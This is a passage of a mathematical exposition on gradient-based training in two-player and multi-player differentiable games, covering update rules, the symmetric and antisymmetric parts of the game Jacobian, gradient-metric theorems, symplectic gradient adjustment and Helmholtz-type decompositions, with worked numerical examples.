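At η = 0.1, the radius grows by about 0.5% per step and about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. Each step runs along the tangent to the current circle, so it ends outside that circle. Bailey and Piliouras prove more generally that if a continuous process conserves a quantity, and the points where that quantity is below any given level form a convex region, then steps along the tangent can never reduce it.

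Smaller steps slow the growth. With η = 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to cover the same 10 units of time, and the radius grows by only 5%, but it still grows without limit if training continues. If the step size instead shrinks during training, the result depends on how fast it shrinks. With a step size of 1/√t at step t, the squared radius after T steps is T + 1 times its starting value, so the players still spiral outward forever. With 1/t, the radius levels off at about 1.9 times its starting value, and the players keep circling there.

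Simultaneous updates with a fixed step can also drive the average position away from the origin. At η = 0.1 and starting from (1, 0), the average is about 0.26 from the origin after 100 steps, 1.4 after 1,000 steps and 105 after 2,000 steps. This happens because the parameters are unbounded; players whose choices lie in a bounded set cannot spiral outward indefinitely. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) cites an earlier proof that total regret in two-dimensional bounded games grows only as √T, so average regret still tends to zero.

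### Taking turns

The same paper studies what happens if the players take turns, which is common in training neural networks because the program doesn't have to store the old parameters. The first player moves to x′ = x − ηy, and the second then responds to the new value by moving to y′ = y + ηx′. These updates conserve

x² + y² − ηxy.

We can check this by substituting the second update into x′² + y′² − ηx′y′, which gives x′² + yy′. This equals xx′ + y², which in turn equals x² + y² − ηxy. The parameters now stay on an ellipse stretched along the line x = y. At η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and starting from (1, 0) the distance from the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026. If the second player moves first, the sign of the ηxy term changes and the ellipse is stretched along x = −y instead.

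With η = 1, the orbit goes through (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), and (0, −1), then returns to (1, 0). Simultaneous updates with the same step size would double the squared radius at every step.

The orbits stay bounded for any step size below 2. Bailey and colleagues also include 2 itself, but at that step size the players move from (1, 0) to (1, 2), then to (−3, −4), then to (5, 6), and keep moving outward.

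Alternating updates also restore the regret guarantee. If we count the first player's loss both before and after its own move, one round contributes (x + x′)y, which equals (x² − x′²)/η. When we add up the rounds, only the terms for the first and last positions remain. Total regret relative to a fixed choice u is then at most (x(0) − u)²/η, whatever the opponent does. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds T, so the bound on average regret falls as 1/T.

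*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that the 1/T rate also holds for bilinear games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one that is not on the boundary of the players' allowed choices. The rate must apply to averages of the players' choices, because the choices themselves never settle under alternating updates in the xy, −xy game.

### Looking ahead

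In an extragradient update, which Bailey and colleagues trace to Korpelevich in 1976, each player first computes a trial step. It then returns to its old position and makes the real move using the slope at the trial point. Here the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), so the real move takes the players to

(x − ηy − η²x, y + ηx − η²y).

The extra terms −η²x and −η²y point toward the origin. Each step multiplies the squared radius by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any step size η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, the radius falls to 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps.

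Optimistic updates have a similar effect without the trial step. Each player moves by twice its current slope minus its previous slope, in effect assuming that the slope will change again by as much as it just did. Bailey and colleagues credit this approach to Rakhlin and Sridharan in 2013 and later work by Daskalakis and others. For step sizes below ½, the squared radius is eventually multiplied by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 at each step. At η = 0.1 this factor is about 0.9899, compared with 0.9901 for extragradient updates.

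### How the update rule changes S

With the same losses, xy and −xy, the players spiral outward, cycle or converge depending on which update rule they use.

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, show how to express the effect of finite steps as a change to the game. They construct a continuous process that follows the actual steps more closely than the original one, with an error per step of order η³ instead of η². For simultaneous updates in a zero-sum game, this process is joint training on modified losses. Each player's modified loss has one extra term that rewards a small slope of its own and another that rewards a large slope for its opponent. In this game the modified losses are

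xy + (η/4)(y² − x²) and −xy + (η/4)(x² − y²).

The first player cannot affect the y² term in its own loss, but it can lower the −x² term by moving x away from zero. The second player has the same incentive with y. In the modified game, S is −η/2 times the identity matrix, and this negative S produces the outward spiral.

The same construction gives S equal to +η/2 times the identity for extragradient updates, which explains why they converge. For alternating updates, S has diagonal entries −η/2 and η/2. The outward push on x and the inward pull on y cancel over each circuit. The losses alone give S = 0 in all these cases, so the split into S and A predicts what finite-step training does only after we include the update rule. (The modified process is an approximation, and Rosca and colleagues warn that it is valid only when errors of order η³ are negligible.)

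This drift also appears when the losses are not bilinear. Rosca and colleagues discuss the Dirac-GAN, a generative adversarial network with one parameter per player, where both losses are nonlinear functions of the product of the parameters. Continuous training again conserves the sum of the squared parameters, and simultaneous steps increase it.

### The four tests

None of these training rules passes the gradient test under any smooth metric because, like the earlier spiral, they all keep turning the parameters near the origin. Their results on the other tests differ. The table lists these results for step sizes below 1, along with the radius after 10 units of time or 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from (1, 0).

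| Training | Radius | Descent test | Recovery test | Average test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 1 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | Passes, with −(x² + y²) | Fails | Fails |
| Alternating steps | 1.02 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Extragradient steps | 0.61 | Passes, with x² + y² | Passes | Passes |

Continuous training fails the descent test because its orbits are closed. A function that decreased all the way around a circle would have to be lower at the end than at the start, but the start and end are the same point. Alternating steps fail for a similar reason, because they return arbitrarily close to any earlier position.

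Simultaneous steps pass the descent test only because −(x² + y²) falls as the players move away from their equilibrium. This function is an odd objective, since neither player gains when it falls. Both losses continue to oscillate between positive and negative values of increasing size.

The recovery test fails in continuous time because a disturbance moves the players to another orbit and nothing brings them back. If something pushes them from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), they stay on the circle of radius 1.5. These orbits are therefore not limit cycles, because nearby trajectories do not approach them. The players' average position over time still tends to the origin after the disturbance.

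## A game with weak attraction and strong rotation

Adding a little curvature to the losses xy and −xy turns the circles into inward spirals. Suppose the player controlling x has loss ½x² + xy and the player controlling y has loss 0.05y² − xy. The simultaneous gradient is ξ = (x + y, 0.1y − x), so J has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0.1). S is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, and A is the same unit rotation as without the curvature. The eigenvalues of J are about 0.55 ± 0.89i. Joint training circles the origin once in about 7 units of time, and each circuit reduces the distance from the origin to about 2% of its previous value.

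The S part of ξ is the gradient of φ = ½(x² + 0.1y²), a bowl whose lowest point is the origin. Training ends at the bottom of this bowl, so we might expect it to descend φ all the way, but it doesn't. At (1, −3) the velocity is (2, 1.3), and φ changes at the rate

1 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) × 1.3 = 1.61.

Half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 1 × 2 + (−3) × 1.3 = −1.9, so training descends this function rather than the one given by the potential part.

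In this game φ is also the sum of the two losses, because the coupling terms cancel. At (1, −3) the first player's loss falls at a rate of 2.7 and the second player's rises at a rate of 4.31, so the sum rises while the players approach their equilibrium.

Starting from (0, −3), φ nearly triples in one unit of time, from 0.45 to about 1.30, while the distance to the origin falls from 3 to about 2.3. The rate of change of φ is −(x² + 0.9xy + 0.01y²), which is positive in about 23% of the directions from the origin. Every circuit passes through these directions, so φ rises during part of each one.

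The height can rise because the bowl is uneven, curving ten times as much along x as along y. Rotation carries the parameters from the shallow side to the steep side faster than the attraction can pull them down. In the first worked example, with losses x² + 3xy and y² − xy, the bowl was rounder and its height fell along every path, so that example didn't show the difference between the two functions.

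Rotation also speeds up the return to the origin, as in the first worked example. Players that start at (0, −3) are about 0.01 from the origin at time 10. If they followed only the S part, they would still be 1.1 away.

### What S and A each settle

Two conditions on J are easy to confuse. The players have a common potential exactly when A is zero everywhere. If S is positive definite, meaning that uᵀSu is positive for every nonzero vector u, then H falls, because it changes at the rate −ξᵀSξ.

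To derive this rate, note that the parameters move at velocity −ξ, so ξ itself changes at the rate −Jξ. Then

dH/dt = ξᵀ(−Jξ) = −ξᵀSξ − ξᵀAξ = −ξᵀSξ,

because the A term cancels, as it did for Hamiltonian games. This holds for curved losses too, with S taken at the current point. At (1, −3), H is 2.845 and falls at rate 4.169. For linear dynamics the squared distance falls too, as in the first worked example.

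Neither condition implies the other, as the games met so far show.

| Losses | A | S | Joint training | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the Cournot profits | Zero | Positive definite | Goes to the equilibrium | Falls |
| xy and xy | Zero | Eigenvalues 1 and −1 | Leaves the saddle | Can rise |
| ½x² + xy and 0.05y² − xy | Not zero | Positive definite | Spirals in | Falls |
| xy and −xy | Not zero | Zero | Circles | Constant |

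A positive definite S is sufficient for convergence here, but not necessary. Changing the second player's loss to −0.05y² − xy gives S an eigenvalue of −0.1, and the second player would then lower its loss by moving away from the origin if x stayed at 0. The origin is therefore neither a local Nash equilibrium nor stable in the sense of Letcher and colleagues. Joint training still spirals into the origin, because the rotation keeps moving the parameters out of the repelling direction and into the attracting one. The squared distance from the origin rises at some points, but x² + xy + y² falls along every path.

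### Changing coordinates

Rotating the axes preserves the split into S and A, but stretching one axis can change it. If w = Pu, where u is the position in the new coordinates and P is an invertible matrix, the Jacobian becomes P⁻¹JP. When P rotates or reflects the axes, P⁻¹ = Pᵀ, so the new Jacobian is PᵀSP + PᵀAP. The first term is still symmetric and the second still antisymmetric, as Letcher and colleagues show. Rescaling every parameter by the same factor also preserves the split, but any other linear change mixes the two parts in some games.

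Replacing y with v = 2y in the spiral game gives a Jacobian with rows (1, 0.5) and (−2, 0.1), and its symmetric part S has eigenvalues of about 1.42 and −0.32. The players move exactly as before, but S is no longer positive definite. The new squared distance, x² + 4y², rises at some points, such as (x, y) = (1, 1). Whether distance is guaranteed to fall therefore depends on the metric, as does the existence of a potential.

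The eigenvalues of J at a fixed point are more robust, because a smooth change of coordinates u = h(w) preserves them. In the new coordinates, the velocity is −Dh ξ, where Dh is the matrix of derivatives of h. When we differentiate this product at a fixed point, the term containing the derivative of Dh vanishes because it multiplies ξ = 0. J therefore becomes Dh J Dh⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

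With two parameters, these eigenvalues tell us how much of the rotation we can remove. Let a be the size of the off-diagonal entries of A, and let s₁ and s₂ be the eigenvalues of S. The eigenvalues of J are then

½(s₁ + s₂) ± √(¼(s₁ − s₂)² − a²).

When a is larger than half the difference between s₁ and s₂, the square root is imaginary and the path spirals. In the spiral game, a is 1 and half the difference is 0.45, which gives an imaginary part of about 0.89. A linear change of coordinates leaves this imaginary part the same, so it can't bring a below 0.89.

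When a is smaller than half the difference, both eigenvalues are real, and we can find coordinates in which A is zero. The game with losses xy and 2xy is of this kind, and there a change of learning rate was enough. A more surprising case has losses ½x² + 0.27xy and 0.05y² − 0.27xy. The interests in the coupling terms are exactly opposed, so no choice of weights gives a potential. But joint training makes 3x + y shrink at the constant rate 0.91 and x + 3y shrink at the constant rate 0.19. If we choose a metric that treats these two combinations as perpendicular and of equal scale, joint training is steepest descent on

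½[0.91(3x + y)² + 0.19(x + 3y)²].

The drawback is an odd metric, in which the x and y axes meet at about 53° instead of 90°. Adjusting each player's learning rate cannot produce such an angle. The metric's definition of distance couples the two players' parameters, although nothing in the training couples them in this way.

### A metric for every Lyapunov function

No fixed change of units removes the spiral's rotation, but a metric that varies from point to point can make the spiral steepest descent everywhere except at the origin. In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) consider movement along −F, where F is a continuous vector field. They prove that if a continuously differentiable function E decreases along the movement wherever F is not zero, then there is a metric on that set in which F is the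 gradient of E, so the movement there is steepest descent on E.

Bárta's later paper *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* extends the theorem to infinitely many dimensions. It splits any small displacement at each point into one part along the level set of E and another along F, and builds a metric that makes these two directions perpendicular. Lengths within the level set can be anything, but the squared length of F must equal the rate at which E falls. The construction needs F to cross the level sets everywhere, which the Lyapunov condition ensures.

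In the spiral game, let E be half the squared distance from the origin. At (1, −3), the velocity makes an angle of 75° with the straight line to the origin, so it is far from steepest descent in Euclidean geometry. If lengths along the level set are kept Euclidean, the construction gives a metric with rows approximately (5.21, −8.78) and (−8.78, 15.82). Multiplying this matrix by ξ = (−2, −1.3) gives the gradient of E, (1, −3), up to rounding. At (1, 0), the metric has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

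Because the dynamics are linear and E is quadratic, this metric depends only on the direction from the origin. It is the same at (0.01, 0) as at (1, 0). As the players spiral in, the metric repeats the same values on every circuit and does not approach a limit, so it has no value at the origin.

A different E would not help, because a metric G that extended continuously to the fixed point would force J to have only real eigenvalues there. With such a metric, Gξ would equal ∇E all around the fixed point. Differentiating at the fixed point gives GJ = E″, where E″ is the matrix of second derivatives of E, and so J = G⁻¹E″. J then has the same eigenvalues as G^(−½)E″G^(−½), which is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. Bárta proves the general result that if J is invertible at a fixed point and has an eigenvalue that is not real, no twice continuously differentiable Lyapunov function has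 a gradient metric that covers the fixed point. He notes that spirals are the typical case, and that they often occur in second-order equations with damping.

The 2012 theorem did not settle when the metric extends. Bílý (2014), in *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points*, looked for conditions under which it extends continuously. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, found conditions for a smooth extension. Their result applies when E has a single critical point, its minimum, with an invertible matrix of second derivatives, and when E and the field are given by power series near that point. The movement must stop at the minimum, E must fall along the movement everywhere else, and J must be symmetric and positive at the minimum when E″ defines the angles.

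For the squared distance, E″ defines ordinary angles, so the extra condition is that A is zero and S is positive definite at the fixed point. The game with coupling 0.27 therefore fails the condition for the squared distance but meets the one for the weighted function above. Whether a metric can absorb a rotation all the way to the fixed point depends on the function we want the players to descend.

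The idea predates 2012. Zimba (2015), in *An apprroach on assymptotic solutions of gradient-like autonomous systems in manifolds*, calls the theorem a new formulation of a 1998 result by McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux for ordinary space. Their paper, *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, writes systems with a Lyapunov function or a conserved quantity in one form, as a matrix multiplied by the gradient of that function or quantity.

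I would not read the theorem as showing that every convergent game has a hidden common goal.

The metric is built from E and the movement, so it can't be independent evidence that the players are pursuing E. It also doesn't single out one function. In the spiral game, the squared distance and H both decrease along every path, as does any sum of the two with positive weights, and each of these functions has its own metrics.

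### Why a closed orbit is different

Under any metric, steepest descent on E lowers E at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. The path can turn by any amount as long as E keeps decreasing, but it can never return to an earlier point. PlanetMath's *gradient system* lists the absence of periodic solutions as a basic property of such systems. The game with losses xy and −xy has circular trajectories. No function can keep decreasing all the way around a circle, so the game has no strict Lyapunov function from which to build a metric.

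For mixed cases, mathematicians use a complete Lyapunov function, which strictly decreases along paths outside the chain-recurrent set but not within it. This set contains the points to which the system can return if we allow arbitrarily small jumps. It contains only the origin in the spiral game and the whole plane in the circling game. If there is a limit cycle, a function can decrease along nearby paths as they approach the cycle, but not on the cycle itself.

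Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, prove that on any closed and bounded region, we can choose how fast a complete Lyapunov function falls outside the chain-recurrent set. Because this speed is partly a matter of choice, it is a poor measure of how quickly the players are making progress.

### Two algorithms that use the parts

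Since H is zero exactly at the fixed points, a designer who wants the players to reach one can add descent on H to their training. Consensus optimization, which Letcher and colleagues credit to Mescheder and colleagues in 2017, replaces ξ with

ξ + λJᵀξ = ξ + λ∇H,

where λ is a positive number. Because Jᵀ = S + Aᵀ, the added term has a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. Symplectic gradient adjustment keeps only the antisymmetric part and uses ξ + λAᵀξ.

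The difference matters when the fixed point is bad. Suppose both players have the loss −½κ(x² + y²), where κ is large and positive. The origin is the worst point for both, and ordinary training moves away from it. Consensus optimization follows the negative of κ(λκ − 1)(x, y), which leads straight to the origin whenever λ is greater than 1/κ. With κ = 10, λ only has to exceed 0.1. Symplectic gradient adjustment does not change the training dynamics in this game, because A is zero.

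The symmetric part of the correction can slow training even at a good fixed point. For a shared loss with curvatures 1 and 0.1, the rates of approach under consensus optimization with λ = 1 become 2 and 0.11, so the fast direction is about 18 times as fast as the slow one instead of 10 times.

In the spiral game, symplectic gradient adjustment with λ = 1 replaces ξ with (2x + 0.9y, 1.1y). The eigenvalues of this linear map are 2 and 1.1, both real, so trajectories no longer spiral. At (1, −3), the angle between the velocity and the line to the origin drops from 75° to 30°, and φ now decreases. The adjusted process, unlike the original one, is steepest descent in some constant metric.

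Letcher and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the method converges locally to a stable fixed point if λ is between 0 and 4/κ, where κ now stands for the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. In the spiral game this allows any λ up to about 4.4. The bound is stricter than necessary for this game, since a direct calculation shows that every positive λ works.

### Choosing the sign of λ

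Symplectic gradient adjustment has a failure of its own. Letcher and colleagues combine a weak repulsion with a strong rotation, using the losses −½εx² − xy and −½εy² + xy with a small positive ε. Ordinary training spirals slowly away from the origin. The adjusted gradient is

(λ − ε)(x, y) + (1 + ελ)(−y, x).

If λ exceeds ε, the first term pulls the players in, and they converge to a point where each player's own loss is at a maximum. Balduzzi and colleagues had left fixed points with mixed curvature for future work. The 2019 paper adds a theorem that the method almost never converges to a point where J has an eigenvalue with negative real part, provided that λ is small, which in this example means it must be below ε.

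The remedy is to give λ the sign of the product of two quantities, ξᵀ∇H and (Aᵀξ)ᵀ∇H. The first equals ξᵀSξ. It is positive when ordinary training lowers H, as it does near an attracting point, and negative when ordinary training raises H. The second is positive when following the negative of the adjustment would lower H. This choice of sign bends the movement toward attracting points and away from repelling ones.

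In the example with weak repulsion, the first quantity, ξᵀ∇H, is −ε‖ξ‖² and the second is ‖ξ‖², so λ should be negative. With ε = 0.1 and λ = −1, the players leave the origin at rate 1.1 instead of 0.1. The sign of ξᵀ∇H is also enough to fix consensus optimization. If we subtract λJᵀξ, with λ > 0, when ξᵀ∇H is negative, the players with loss −½κ(x² + y²) move away from the origin faster than before.

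The published algorithm divides the product by the number of parameters, adds ε = 0.1 as a slight bias toward stable points, and sets λ to the sign of the result, 1 or −1. Close enough to a fixed point, the added 0.1 always makes λ equal 1, because the product shrinks with the fourth power of the distance. In this game that happens within about 1.18 of the origin, so players that start there still converge to the repelling point if they take small steps.

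### Step sizes under strong rotation

In continuous time, rotation did no harm to the spiral game and even helped. With finite steps it can prevent convergence. Letcher and colleagues test this with the losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy. S is the identity matrix and A is a rotation of size 10, so the eigenvalues of J are 1 ± 10i. One step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

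(1 − η)² + (10η)² = 1 − 2η + 101η².

This is below 1 only if η is less than 2/101, or about 0.0198. Without the coupling, any step size below 2 would work. Each step is at an angle of about 84° to the line to the origin, so a long step ends farther from the origin, much as a step along a tangent to a circle ends outside the circle.

Ordinary training converged very slowly with a step size of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1. With symplectic gradient adjustment, training converged faster at the first two step sizes and began to overshoot only at 0.1. The table gives the factor by which one step multiplies the distance, calculated for λ = 0.1.

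| Step size | Ordinary training | Adjusted, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.895 |
| 0.032 | 1.020 | 0.709 |
| 0.1 | 1.345 | 0.906 |

With a step size of 0.01, which is nearly optimal for ordinary training, ordinary training takes about 139 steps to halve the distance to the origin. The adjustment with λ = 0.1 takes about 6, and it converges with step sizes up to 0.109. A larger λ is not always better. With λ = 1 the adjusted gradient is 101(x, y), which takes the players almost exactly to the origin in a single step of size 0.01 but diverges at a step size of 0.032.

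A four-player version has even weaker attraction. Each player controls one parameter, every pair has opposed coupling terms of size 1, and S is 0.01 times the identity. Ordinary training would need a learning rate below about 0.0034 to converge. Letcher and colleagues compare symplectic gradient adjustment with the optimistic updates described earlier, and find that the optimistic updates are considerably slower at every learning rate and diverge at rates above 0.22.

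### Whose objective is H?

These algorithms make H fall faster, but not all of the descent comes from the players' losses. In the spiral game at (1, −3), ordinary training already lowers H at rate 4.17, and the adjustment with λ = 1 raises the rate to 7.52. In the game with losses xy and −xy, ordinary training keeps H constant, so all of the descent comes from the designer's adjustment.

The adjustment can also make a player act against its own interest. At (1, −1.5) in the spiral game, the slope of the first player's loss in x is −0.5, so raising x would lower its loss. But the adjusted gradient in x is 0.65, so the player lowers x, and this movement alone raises its loss at rate 0.325. Across both players, the adjusted gradient still agrees with the original gradient ξ, since their inner product is always ‖ξ‖². Letcher and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the same agreement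 within each player's own block of parameters.

Letcher and colleagues accept the sacrifice openly. They want stable fixed points because, for example, these give good images in generative adversarial networks, and they write that the players are "but a means to an end". This is sensible for an engineer, but the goal then comes from outside the game. Another designer may want to avoid settling at a fixed point. They mention a method that does this by setting two objectives against each other so that an agent keeps searching for new experiences.

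## Games with curved losses, where the two parts need not form two games

In most of the examples so far, J is the same at every point, so splitting J into S and A also splits the game into two simpler games. With curved losses J varies, and S may not belong to any game. Suppose the player controlling x has loss xy² and the player controlling y has loss ½y². Then ξ = (y², y), which gives these matrices:

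| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0, 2y | 0, 1 |
| S | 0, y | y, 1 |
| A | 0, y | −y, 0 |

If S were the matrix of second derivatives of some function φ, its second row would give the rates at which φ's slope in y changes, which are y as x moves and 1 as y moves. Going around the unit square from the origin, moving in x first, the slope would change by 0, 1, −1 and −1. These changes add up to −1, so the slope would need two different values at the origin, and no such φ can exist. No field can have Jacobian A either, because its second component would change by 1 around the same square.

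Near any one point, ξ is nearly linear, so S and A have the same meaning there as before. But the potentials that fit at neighbouring points need not combine into a single function.

The game is nevertheless easy to train. During joint training y shrinks as e⁻ᵗ, while x − ½y² stays constant because its rate of change is −y² + y². Players that start at (0, 1) follow a parabola to (−½, 0) and stop there. In the coordinates u = x − ½y² and y, joint training is ordinary gradient descent on ½y². The game therefore passes the gradient test under a metric in which u and y are perpendicular. Unlike the metric for the spiral game, this one is smooth at the fixed points too. So joint training can be gradient descent on a single objective even when S has no potential.

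### Why Hamiltonian games are linear

Curvature leaves almost no room for Hamiltonian games. Suppose J is antisymmetric everywhere and the losses are smooth enough for ξ to have second derivatives. Write Tᵢⱼₖ for the second derivative of the i-th component of ξ in the j-th and k-th parameters. Exchanging the first two indices changes the sign, because J is antisymmetric. Exchanging the last two changes nothing, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Doing both moves the first index to the end:

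1. Tᵢⱼₖ = −Tⱼᵢₖ = −Tⱼₖᵢ.
2. By the same two exchanges, Tⱼₖᵢ = −Tₖᵢⱼ and Tₖᵢⱼ = −Tᵢⱼₖ.
3. Combining these gives Tᵢⱼₖ = −Tᵢⱼₖ, so Tᵢⱼₖ = 0.

All second derivatives of ξ are zero, so J is constant and ξ is a linear function plus a constant vector. The losses can still contain curved dummy terms. Joint training moves the whole parameter space rigidly, so two runs from different starting points always stay the same distance apart.

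It follows that a game is the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game exactly when A is the same at every point. A is constant in any such sum because the potential part adds nothing to A and the Hamiltonian part adds a constant matrix. Conversely, if A is constant, subtracting Aw from ξ (where w is the position) leaves a field whose Jacobian is symmetric, so that field is a gradient. The game with losses xy² and ½y² is not such a sum, because the off-diagonal entries of A are y and −y, which vary with position.

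### Splitting the field itself

Letcher and colleagues call the split of J a generalized Helmholtz decomposition, after a theorem of vector calculus. The classical theorem splits the field instead of its Jacobian. It writes

ξ = ∇φ + v,

where v has zero divergence. The divergence of a field is the trace of its Jacobian, the sum of the rates at which each component changes with its own parameter. It measures how training changes volumes. If many runs start in a small region, joint training shrinks the region's volume at a relative rate equal to the divergence of ξ, and following v alone keeps the volume constant.

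For losses xy² and ½y², one solution is φ = ½y² and v = (y², 0). The remainder v is also a game, which we get by subtracting φ from both losses. But its Jacobian, with rows (0, 2y) and (0, 0), is not antisymmetric. Half of the 2y goes into A and half into S, so S doesn't match the second derivatives of φ.

In three dimensions, A has three independent entries, which form the curl vector. In four dimensions, A has six, too many for a vector of four components, so the theorem must be stated differently.

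With two parameters, every divergence-free field v has a function F for which v = (∂F/∂y, −∂F/∂x), and following v keeps F constant. Zhou and colleagues give an example with payoffs xy and −xy − x³y. If we treat these as losses, the players travel the same curves in the opposite direction. The field ξ = (y, −x − x³) is not linear, so the game is not Hamiltonian, and H changes during training. But the players still move around closed curves, on which F = ½x² + ¼x⁴ + ½y² is constant.

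With three or more parameters there may be no conserved function. Suppose three players control x, y and z and have losses x(sin z + cos y), y(sin x + cos z) and z(sin y + cos x). Each loss is linear in the player's own parameter, so the field has zero divergence. This field is the ABC flow, a standard example from fluid dynamics, and some of its paths are chaotic. Those paths move through a region of space instead of staying on the surfaces that a conserved function would define.

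### Why the split is not unique

If h is harmonic, meaning that its unmixed second derivatives add up to zero, then ∇h is divergence-free. We can add ∇h to the gradient part and subtract it from v without changing ξ.

The earlier zero-sum game with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²) shows how much freedom this leaves. Its field, (2x, −2y), is the gradient of x² − y² and also has zero divergence. Joint training multiplies x by e⁻²ᵗ and y by e²ᵗ, so it both descends x² − y² and conserves xy. Players that start at (1, 0.1) are near (0.14, 0.74) after one unit of time. At that point xy is still 0.1, while x² − y² has fallen from 0.99 to about −0.53. Descent on x² − y² and motion along a level set of xy describe the field equally well.

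A boundary condition can make the split unique, but different conditions give different splits. On the disc of radius 1, one common condition makes v run parallel to the boundary. The gradient part is then the whole field, and v is zero. Another common condition makes φ constant on the boundary. Then φ is constant throughout the disc, and v is the whole field.

### Decompositions on unbounded parameter space

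Hodge's theorem extends Helmholtz's to any number of dimensions and to curved spaces. Its usual form requires a compact space, such as the surface of a sphere, and splits each field into a gradient, a divergence-free part built from an antisymmetric field, and a harmonic part. A steady flow around a ring is harmonic. It has no curl or divergence, but it isn't a gradient because it flows in a closed loop. A complete decomposition of this kind exists for finite games. But neural network parameters range over an unbounded space, so Letcher and colleagues left the connection to Hodge's theorem open.

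Zhou and colleagues address this gap by requiring each loss and its first and second derivatives to be square-integrable, meaning that the integral of the square over the whole space is finite. The fields then belong to a Hilbert space, where every closed subspace has an orthogonal complement. In unbounded space there is no separate harmonic part, because every curl-free field there is a gradient. The restriction also removes the ambiguity of the previous example, since no nonzero square-integrable field is both curl-free and divergence-free.

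They give two decompositions, which differ in how they measure the size of a field.

| Measure of size | Gradient part | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|
| The field and its first derivatives | An exact potential game | Divergence-free if the losses vanish outside a bounded region; otherwise its divergence satisfies a weaker equation |
| The field only | Approximated as closely as we like by gradients of square-integrable functions | Exactly divergence-free |

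Both also allow dummy terms, which they call the non-strategic part. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a decomposition in which both parts are exact games is unlikely, if not impossible.

The two decompositions seem to produce fields that differ less than the table suggests. A square-integrable field is a sum of waves. A wave is curl-free if it points along the direction in which it varies, and divergence-free if it points perpendicular to that direction. Both measures of size weight a wave by a number that depends only on its wavelength, so both decompositions should divide each wave in the same way. The weaker equation also has no nonzero square-integrable solution. So where both decompositions apply, they should give the same two fields, one exactly a gradient and the other exactly divergence-free. However, φ itself may not be square-integrable.

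Joint training on the gradient part descends φ. For the divergence-free part, Zhou and colleagues prove recurrence if the players stay in a bounded region, meaning that almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This happens because training preserves volume. A small set of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, so in a bounded region it must eventually overlap places it has already occupied.

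Without the bound, the players can escape to infinity, as they do when both have the loss xy, whose ξ is also divergence-free.

Methods that look for equilibria by checking second derivatives also work poorly in divergence-free games. At a local Nash equilibrium, no player's loss can curve downward in that player's own parameters. In a divergence-free game these curvatures add up to zero, so each must be zero, and the usual test cannot tell a minimum from a maximum.

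No polynomial except zero is square-integrable. For example, the integral of (xy)² over a square from −R to R in each direction is 4R⁶/9, which grows without limit as R increases. The first derivatives of xy also fail the condition, as does its mixed second derivative, which is 1 everywhere. This excludes the Cournot game, the spiral game and the polynomial examples Zhou and colleagues use to illustrate their results. We could make the losses fade to zero outside a large region, but φ depends on the field everywhere, so the split inside the region would depend on how the losses fade.

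### A limit cycle from two simple parts

For games that mix the two parts, Zhou and colleagues offer simulations but no guarantees. Even when the split is exact and unambiguous, the whole can behave like neither part. Suppose the losses are

ℓ₁ = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, ℓ₂ = y⁴/4 − y²/2 − xy.

Here S is diagonal with entries 3x² − 1 and 3y² − 1, and A is constant. The game is therefore the sum of a potential game with φ = (x⁴ + y⁴)/4 − (x² + y²)/2 and the game with losses xy and −xy.

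| Game | Fixed points | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Potential part | Nine, including minima at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | Settles at one of the minima from almost every start |
| Hamiltonian part | The origin | Circles the origin |
| Whole game | The origin | Approaches a single limit cycle from every other start |

We can prove the last row without solving the equations. The squared distance from the origin, r² = x² + y², changes at the rate 2(r² − x⁴ − y⁴), and x⁴ + y⁴ always lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴. So r² rises when it is between 0 and 1 and falls when it is above 2, and every path that starts away from the origin ends up in or approaches the ring 1 ≤ r² ≤ 2.

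The players also keep turning, with angular speed 1 + xy(x² − y²)/r². The fraction has absolute value at most r²/4, so the speed is at least ½ in the ring, and the ring contains no fixed point. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path that stays in a bounded part of the plane, away from fixed points, must approach a closed orbit. This applies to any path that stays in the ring.

There is only one such orbit. The divergence of ξ is 3r² − 2, which is at least 1 in the ring, so training shrinks every area there. If there were two closed orbits, training would carry the area between them onto itself, and that area could not shrink.

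Numerically, r² varies between about 1.1 and 1.6 on the cycle, and one circuit takes about 7 units of time. The players pass each minimum of φ at a distance of about 0.2 but never settle there. At (1, 1), the potential part is zero, and the coupling terms move the players away with velocity (−1, 1). Along the cycle, φ varies between about −0.24 and −0.46, compared with −0.5 at its minima.

Whether the players stop depends on the strength of the coupling. If we replace the coupling terms with cxy and −cxy, stable fixed points remain near the four minima when c is below 1/√8, or about 0.354. At c = 0.2, players that start near (1, 1) settle near (0.87, 1.08). As c rises to the threshold, each stable point merges with a saddle, and both disappear. For any larger c, the origin is the only fixed point.

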